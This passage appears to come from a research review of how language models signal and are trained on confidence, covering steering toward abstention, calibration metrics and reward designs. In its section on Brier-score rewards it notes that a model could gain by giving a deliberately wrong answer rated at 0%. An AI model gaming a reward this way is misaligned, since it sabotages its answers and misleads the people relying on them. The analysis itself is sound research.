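In Llama, about 80 uncertain errors and 13 confident ones became abstentions, but so did 63 right answers. Gemma did much better, with about 60 uncertain errors and a dozen confident ones becoming abstentions, along with only 5 right answers.

The probe's direction also raised abstention on uncertain errors, by 32 points in Llama, 28 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. It was clearly weaker than the difference of means only in Llama. So in these models, the direction that predicts a missing right answer does change abstention. But most of what it predicts is abstention itself, and the λ that worked best for this probe was 3 to 32 times the average variance, which already moves the direction partway to the difference of means.

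Steering seldom made the models answer correctly. For a few of the wrong answers, the model had given the right answer in at least one of five samples. Steering corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% each in Qwen and Gemma. Steering along a random direction did about as well, correcting 6% each in Llama and Qwen and 9% in Gemma.

### Answers close to the threshold

Uncertain errors turned into abstentions more easily than confident errors at every steering strength and for every direction, including the random one. The steering vector points the same way for every question, so the difference must come from the state the model was already in.

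Suppose the score for "I don't know" is 0.5 below the score for the model's answer on one question and 4 below it on another. Any push that raises the score for "I don't know" by 1 will make the model abstain on the first question but not the second. The push needn't have anything to do with uncertainty, and a random push will sometimes be enough.

The definition of an uncertain error makes this explanation more likely. The samples that didn't repeat the wrong answer could have been other wrong answers or "I don't know". The model probably already abstained about half the time on some of these questions.

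This makes the random-direction baseline especially important for abstention. Subtracting the random effect leaves 37 points in Llama, 21 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, so the "unknown" direction itself has a substantial effect. In Qwen, however, a random push of the same size would have produced almost a third of the original effect. The baseline would be more reliable if Sadeghi and Becker had shown how much the result varies between random directions. The same caution applies to Kumaran and colleagues' abstention steering in Gemma 3.

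These effects of random directions may be compatible with Itai and colleagues' null result from a single run with random vectors, because an effect on the few questions close to the threshold may barely change the average over all questions. In Llama, 7% of the 180 uncertain errors is about 13 questions out of 4,000, which would add 0.3 percentage points to the overall abstention rate. The best comparison would test random and chosen directions on questions where the model was equally close to abstaining.

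Confident errors matter most to users, because neither the model's wording nor repeated sampling reveals them, and they were the hardest to turn into abstentions. In Llama, large numbers of them became abstentions only at the greatest steering strength, which raised abstention by 40 points on confident errors but also by 33 points on right answers. Models make confident errors even on questions they could answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models made 10% to 40% of their errors on such questions with high certainty, and *HACK* (2025) gives a similar range of 9% to 43%.

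With the same loss of right answers, steering only the questions that the probe flagged turned 29% of Llama's uncertain errors into abstentions, compared with 25% when the researchers steered every question. The figures were 25% and 12% in Qwen, and 17% and 15% in Gemma. This suggests that the probe picks up some information that the models don't use when deciding whether to abstain, but the loss was only four right answers in Qwen and in Gemma, so a few answers could change the comparison. Flagging questions by entropy worked better than the probe in Llama, so the useful information may be available from the output.

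### What would count as use of the accuracy signal

The experiment would need a vector built from wrong and right answers, excluding abstentions. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test a direction built from wrong answers alone. The wrong and right answers should also have similar first-token entropy. Otherwise, the vector may represent the model's confidence in an answer and give no further information about whether it is right.

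If the model uses the direction that predicts errors when it decides whether to abstain, removing that direction should make its abstentions worse at separating wrong answers from right ones, and by more than removing random directions does. A change in how often the model abstains isn't enough to show this, as with average confidence ratings. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features shared by their truth probe and Gemma's answers, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The features influenced the answers, but removing them made the answers no more accurate.

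Another useful test would compare confident errors with right answers that the model repeats just as consistently. If a moderate push made the model abstain on more of the errors than of the right answers, it must have been closer to abstaining on the errors beforehand. That would suggest that something related to accuracy, other than consistency, affects whether the model abstains. The published figures don't allow this comparison, because the right answers include inconsistent ones.

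If a vector predicts errors well but affects abstention no more than random vectors do at any layer, that is evidence that the model doesn't use it to decide when to abstain. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a result of this kind for small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could decode many facts about the puzzle from the network's state, but removing the probes' directions changed the network's behavior only slightly, about as much as removing random directions. Replacing the whole state had a much larger effect, which shows that the experiment could detect an effect.

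If steering along the probe's direction didn't change abstention, that result alone would be weaker evidence, because the best probe for truthfulness was a poor steering vector in all three of Sadeghi and Becker's models. The result would be more convincing if steering along the difference of means also failed to change abstention, while another vector of the same strength did change it at the same layer.

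## What the experiments imply for training away overconfidence

Steering and ablation change a model's confidence only while an experimenter is intervening. A lasting correction would have to come from training, and which kind would help depends on why the confidence ratings are too high. The experiments suggest three possible causes, and each could explain some of the errors.

### Three diagnoses

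If a model has an accuracy signal that its ratings don't reflect, as Miao and Ungar argue, training should connect the two and can leave the rest of the network unchanged. A probe with a higher AUROC than the ratings is the sign of this problem. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found such a gap, of 0.09 to 0.15, for recall and logical reasoning. A probe with a lower ECE isn't enough to show the problem. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the probe's ECE was about half that of the model's stated probabilities (0.044 against 0.093), but their AUROCs were almost the same (0.756 and 0.758). When the model stated 93%, it was right about 70% of the time, and rescaling could correct most of that overconfidence without training.

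The ratings may instead depend on an internal state that mostly reflects willingness to commit to an answer, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* proposes. Teaching the model to report that state more faithfully wouldn't help, because the state is only weakly related to accuracy. Training would have to make the state depend more on the evidence for the answer. The state also seems to influence abstention, so such training could change which questions the model declines.

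Finally, some errors may be undetectable from the hidden states. Llama's repeated answer of 6 to a third divided by a half could be one of these. Suppose a model's hidden states don't distinguish between 100 answers, 80 of which are right. The best it can do is give them all 80% confidence. If it currently gives them all 99%, training can only lower its confidence in right and wrong answers equally. To give the wrong answers lower confidence than the right ones, the model would need more knowledge or a tool such as a calculator.

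### What a Brier-score reward encourages

Suppose training penalizes a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence c and the outcome. If its answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the rating, and the first is zero only if c = p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

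Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the other half. If its ratings can depend on a signal that distinguishes the halves, it can state 0.9 and 0.3. The expected penalties are then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, for an average of 0.15. If they can't, its best choice is to state its overall accuracy of 0.6 every time, for an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the incentive to use the signal.

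Training also gives the model an incentive merely to lower its ratings. If the model starts by stating 0.95 for everything, its penalty is 0.35² + 0.24, or about 0.36. Lowering every rating to 0.6 reduces the penalty by 0.12, more than the further 0.09 reduction available from using the signal. The penalty can therefore fall a lot during training even if the ratings still don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The constant rating of 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5, compared with 0.81 for the ratings of 0.9 and 0.3.

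A reward for correct answers alone provides neither incentive. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so on a question with p = 0.9 the expected reward is 0.9 whatever confidence rating the model gives. The ratings can then drift as a side effect of other changes. This may explain why Qwen's ratings became worse at predicting errors when Devic and colleagues trained it on mathematics.

Using the Brier penalty alone causes another problem if training can also change the answers. A deliberately wrong answer with a rating of 0% has a penalty of zero, the same as a right answer with a rating of 100%. One solution is to reward correctness as well, as in RLCR, a method described in *When Words Fall Short* (2026). *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the rating. This is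 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If the rating equals the probability p that the answer is right, the expected reward is p², so answers that are more likely to be right have a higher expected reward. Another solution is to hold the answers fixed while training the ratings.

Even a well-designed reward encourages the model to use any cue that predicts accuracy, not just its internal assessment of its answer. If the easy half of the questions were about geography and the hard half about chemistry, a model could get the full benefit by basing its confidence rating only on the subject. Such a rating would probably fail on new subjects, which is one reason to test trained models on questions unlike those in training.

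### Four ways to change the incentive

Ordinary training on human preferences may itself reward overconfidence. It typically uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores the language model's outputs. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores reward models gave the same response when it ended with a random high confidence rating (7 to 10) and a random low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave the response a higher score with the high rating, even when it was the rejected response in a pair. In two pairs of language models, the version from before preference training also gave a wider range of ratings on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, while the later version gave mostly high ones. This suggests that preference training is one source of the inflated ratings in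 instruction-tuned models, a question that Zhang and colleagues' comparison of thirty models left open.

Leng and colleagues propose two changes. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high ratings on chosen responses and low ratings on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, scores each response without its rating and then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(c − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the rating and r̄ is a running average of recent scores. If the average is 1 and a response scores 3, a rating of 90% raises the reward to 4.6 and a rating of 10% lowers it to 1.4. If the response scores −1 instead, a rating of 90% lowers the reward to −2.6 and a rating of 10% raises it to 0.6.

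Neither method uses correct answers, which makes both easy to apply, but they therefore train the confidence ratings to follow the reward model's preferences instead of the truth. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence c, so a model that maximized it would state 100% whenever it expected its response to score above average and 0% whenever it expected a below-average score.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do use correctness. Their method, which gives the paper its name, looks at the probability qᵢ that the model assigns to each possible rating i from 0 to N, and minimizes

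Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier penalty averaged over all the ratings the model might give. The expected loss is a weighted average with the qᵢ as weights, so the model minimizes it by putting all its probability on the single best rating. Li and colleagues prove that this is the one closest to the true chance of being right. Training took only 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining several facts.

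*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward, log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected reward is again highest when the stated confidence c equals the probability p of being right, but this rule punishes extreme overconfidence more than the Brier rule does. When the confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, the Brier penalty goes from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The model writes its answer first, and training then rewards only the confidence rating, so the model gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

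Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, attribute overconfidence to a different cause, that a model's confidence ratings barely depend on its answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each rating. For many pairs of answers, these probabilities were nearly the same.

That comparison probably overstates the problem, because two wrong answers should get similar ratings. The four options of an MMLU question form six pairs, and three of these contain only wrong options, so an ideal rater would show no difference on half the pairs. The ratings from Gemma 3 27B and from the models in Zhao and colleagues' circuit study also varied with the answer shown. The ratings may depend on the answer but not much on whether it is right.

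To train against this fault, Seo and colleagues took TriviaQA questions the model answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The training loss pushes the two sets of rating probabilities apart, raises the average rating of the right answer above that of the wrong one, and pushes the two averages to add up to 1. The two average-rating terms are both zero only when the right answer gets 1 and the wrong one gets 0, so the loss encourages separation more than graded confidence. The training set also leaves out questions the model gets wrong by default, where undetectable errors would be most common.

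### Lower ratings or better ones

The table shows results for versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters. The PPO-M and PPO-C rows are averages of the published figures for six question sets that the model answered without written reasoning. The "before" values in those two rows are for a model given standard preference training, while those in the other rows are for the model before the new training.

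| Training and test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-M, six sets | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C, six sets | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA (trained on) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| ConfTuner, four other sets | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA (trained on) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Rewarding Doubt, CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
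| Rewarding Doubt, MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| ADVICE, TriviaQA (trained on) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| ADVICE, MMLU | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| ADVICE, LogiQA | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

PPO-M and PPO-C lowered the confidence ratings without making them more informative. Leng and colleagues describe the AUROC as consistently higher, but the average AUROC hardly changes. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the two methods on TriviaQA, the AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.54, below the ordinary instruction-tuned model's 0.59. Removing the reward models' bias toward confident answers is still worthwhile, but it doesn't give the model an incentive to use its accuracy signal.

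The other three methods did more than lower every rating, since they also improved discrimination, including on question sets not used in training. For ConfTuner on HotpotQA, though, most of the improvement was in the overall level of confidence. Its ECE fell by more than 90%, while its AUROC rose by only 0.05.

Discrimination and calibration can also transfer separately. On CommonsenseQA, Rewarding Doubt barely changed ECE but raised AUROC by 0.10. The ratings became better at ranking the answers, but their average level was still wrong, which rescaling them on a few CommonsenseQA questions might fix. AUROC rose much more on TriviaQA, by 0.27, so some of what the model learned was probably specific to trivia questions.

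In another ConfTuner experiment, the improvement depended on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on grade-school mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA, its AUROC on the mathematics problems rose from 0.50 to 0.70, but its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.66, slightly below the untrained model's 0.69. If the training had taught Llama a general ability to consult an accuracy signal, both scores should have improved.

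Seo and colleagues argue that ADVICE, which makes ratings depend on the answer, generalizes better than ConfTuner. They report that ADVICE did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on new question sets, but in their published table it did better in only 16. Eight of those 16 come from Llama, for which they used a ConfTuner model that Li and colleagues had trained on other data. For Mistral and Gemma, they trained both methods on the same questions. Each method did better in eight of those comparisons, and ConfTuner had the higher AUROC in all four comparisons of discrimination.

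### Where the new information comes from

Better discrimination between right and wrong answers could come from an existing signal that the ratings had not reflected, a new ability to judge answers, or cues in the questions. Li and colleagues offer evidence for the first possibility. They left Llama unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its last hidden state, starting from the weights that Llama normally uses to choose its next word.

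| Average AUROC | Untrained ratings | Classifier on the untrained model | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.688 | 0.736 | 0.738 |
| Four other sets | 0.568 | 0.636 | 0.658 |

The classifier achieved nearly all of ConfTuner's improvement on HotpotQA and about three-quarters of it on the other datasets. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the untrained model's last hidden state, and a different linear readout could recover it. This is good evidence that the model's original ratings didn't use a signal that was available, although it doesn't show that ConfTuner learned to use the same signal as the classifier.

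Rewarding Doubt seems to have trained a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than a probe on the model's hidden states could. On TriviaQA, the trained model's confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.817 for the probe. The ratings also did better in three of four other models, but in Gemma 2 9B the probe was slightly ahead (0.869 against 0.865). Training might have made the model compute something new about its answers, or it might have taught the model to use a signal that this probe couldn't read. The comparisons are imperfect because the probe and the ratings apparently judged different sets of answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, where the difference was largest, the answers the probe judged were right 25% of the time and the trained model's were right 42% of the time.

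Another ConfTuner result shows that informative ratings don't require access to the answering model's own uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's hidden states, so it must have judged the difficulty of the questions or the plausibility of the answers. Training a model to rate its own answers could teach it the same skill. Its ratings would then be useful, but the model would not be reporting an internal signal about its own knowledge.

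Some of the information in the ratings comes from the question alone. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama for its rating before its answer, the average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.67 when the answer came first and 0.59 for the untrained model. More than half of the improvement therefore remained when the rating came before the answer.

Seo and colleagues tested whether confidence ratings depend on the answer by replacing its tokens with meaningless padding. Before training, the models still gave mostly high ratings, but after training, the replacement lowered their ratings. This is good evidence that the trained ratings depend on the presence of an answer, although padding might lower confidence for other reasons because it is such an unusual input. The test doesn't show that the ratings depend on whether the answer is right, because the ratings would also fall if they were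 based only on how plausible the answer looked.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) studies which signals trained confidence follows, and how this depends on how similar the test questions are to the training data. Before training, the correlation between the models' ratings and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training, it was 0.73, but this confidence was read from a linear probe trained together with the model, not from a rating in words. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of measuring confidence differently.

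(Some methods avoid words altogether. *GrACE* (2026) trains a model so that the similarity between its last hidden state and a special token's vector gives its confidence directly.)

### Hidden states before and after training

Among the developers of these four methods, Seo and colleagues came closest to comparing a model's internals before and after training. They used attention to estimate how much the rating draws on the answer, and the estimate was higher after training. Attention patterns show where information could flow, but not what that information is or whether it affects the rating.

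Guo and colleagues compared the hidden states themselves. Using the reward described earlier, they trained a model to state its confidence after answering factual questions. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Rating every answer at 36% would have scored 0.23, so the trained ratings did distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers rated above 50% also fell, from 88.5% to 3.2% in one evaluation, but this is less informative because, with accuracy this low, a constant rating of 36% would have lowered it to zero.

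The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to hidden states at earlier layers, to see how the rating forms. In the original model, the rating ended up leaning strongly toward high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted it toward low digits for many of the wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues also compared the two models' hidden states using a measure called CKA, which is 1 if the states for different examples have the same pattern of similarities in both models. At the position of the confidence rating, CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence structure the model already had. For comparison, they trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty while it reasoned, and CKA fell progressively in the late layers, so the measure can detect at least some changes.

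These results fit the idea that training mainly connects the rating to an existing signal. But CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the states vary most, so a new signal along one weak direction could change the ratings while leaving CKA close to 1. The researchers also plotted the states and found them more neatly ordered by confidence after training, but they colored the plot by the model's own ratings. A plot colored by correctness would better show whether the states had improved or only the ratings. They also tried patching a single token's state, and call the results suggestive rather than definitive.

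*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) connects the two more directly by using a probe's estimate as the training target. The probe, trained only on TriviaQA, had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC than the model's ratings. On a second set of factual questions, the probe's ECE stayed nearly as low, while the ratings' ECE more than doubled. The signal was most stable about 60% to 65% of the way through the network. But a model could learn to imitate the probe's estimates from the text of the question and answer without using the signal the probe reads, so success on this target would not show that the signal causes the model's stated confidence.

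### Repeating the swaps and ablations

Researchers could test whether training has created a real link by repeating the earlier causal experiments on the same model before and after training. In Gemma 3, a good place to start is the newline after the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues found that changing the model's internal state affected its confidence rating.

The swap experiment would need pairs of answers that the original model rated the same but to which a probe trained to predict correctness assigns different probabilities, such as 30% and 90%. The researchers would exchange the newline states within each pair and compare the effect with exchanges between answers that have similar probe estimates. If the original model does not use the accuracy signal and training has connected it to the ratings, the exchanges should change the trained model's ratings but not the original's. Some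 pairs should be different answers to the same question, so that familiarity with the subject could not explain the change.

The pairs need to match on the original model's ratings, not the trained model's. If training had worked perfectly, two answers with the same rating from the trained model would also have the same estimated chance of being right. The experiment would then have no difference to transfer, and its null result would look like a failure.

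In the ablation experiment, researchers would remove from both models the probe's direction or, preferably, the difference between the average states of right and wrong answers. Removing either should reduce the AUROC of the trained ratings more than removing random directions does, and should reduce that of the original ratings only a little. If the trained ratings stay just as informative, they may depend on the wording of the question or on another copy of the signal, such as the one Gemma seems to hold at the last token of the answer.

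Copying states between the original model and the trained one could also show which part training changed. At the newline, in a layer before the rating forms, the predictions are:

| Copied state | If training changed only how later layers read it | If training changed what it contains |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model into the trained one | Ratings stay informative | Ratings become less informative |
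| From the trained model into the original one | Ratings stay uninformative | Ratings become more informative |

The first pattern would support the view that a usable signal was present but not reflected in the ratings. The second would suggest that training had changed the state itself, which would be necessary if that state had mainly reflected willingness to commit. The method works only if the two models still represent information similarly, and Guo and colleagues' CKA results suggest that this is realistic for confidence training.

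Testing abstention is a simpler check that doesn't require access to hidden states. After training only the confidence ratings, researchers could ask the model in a separate prompt whether to give or withhold each answer. If training had made the shared state follow accuracy, the model should also become better at withholding its wrong answers. If training had improved only the ratings, the model would still give and withhold the same answers as before.
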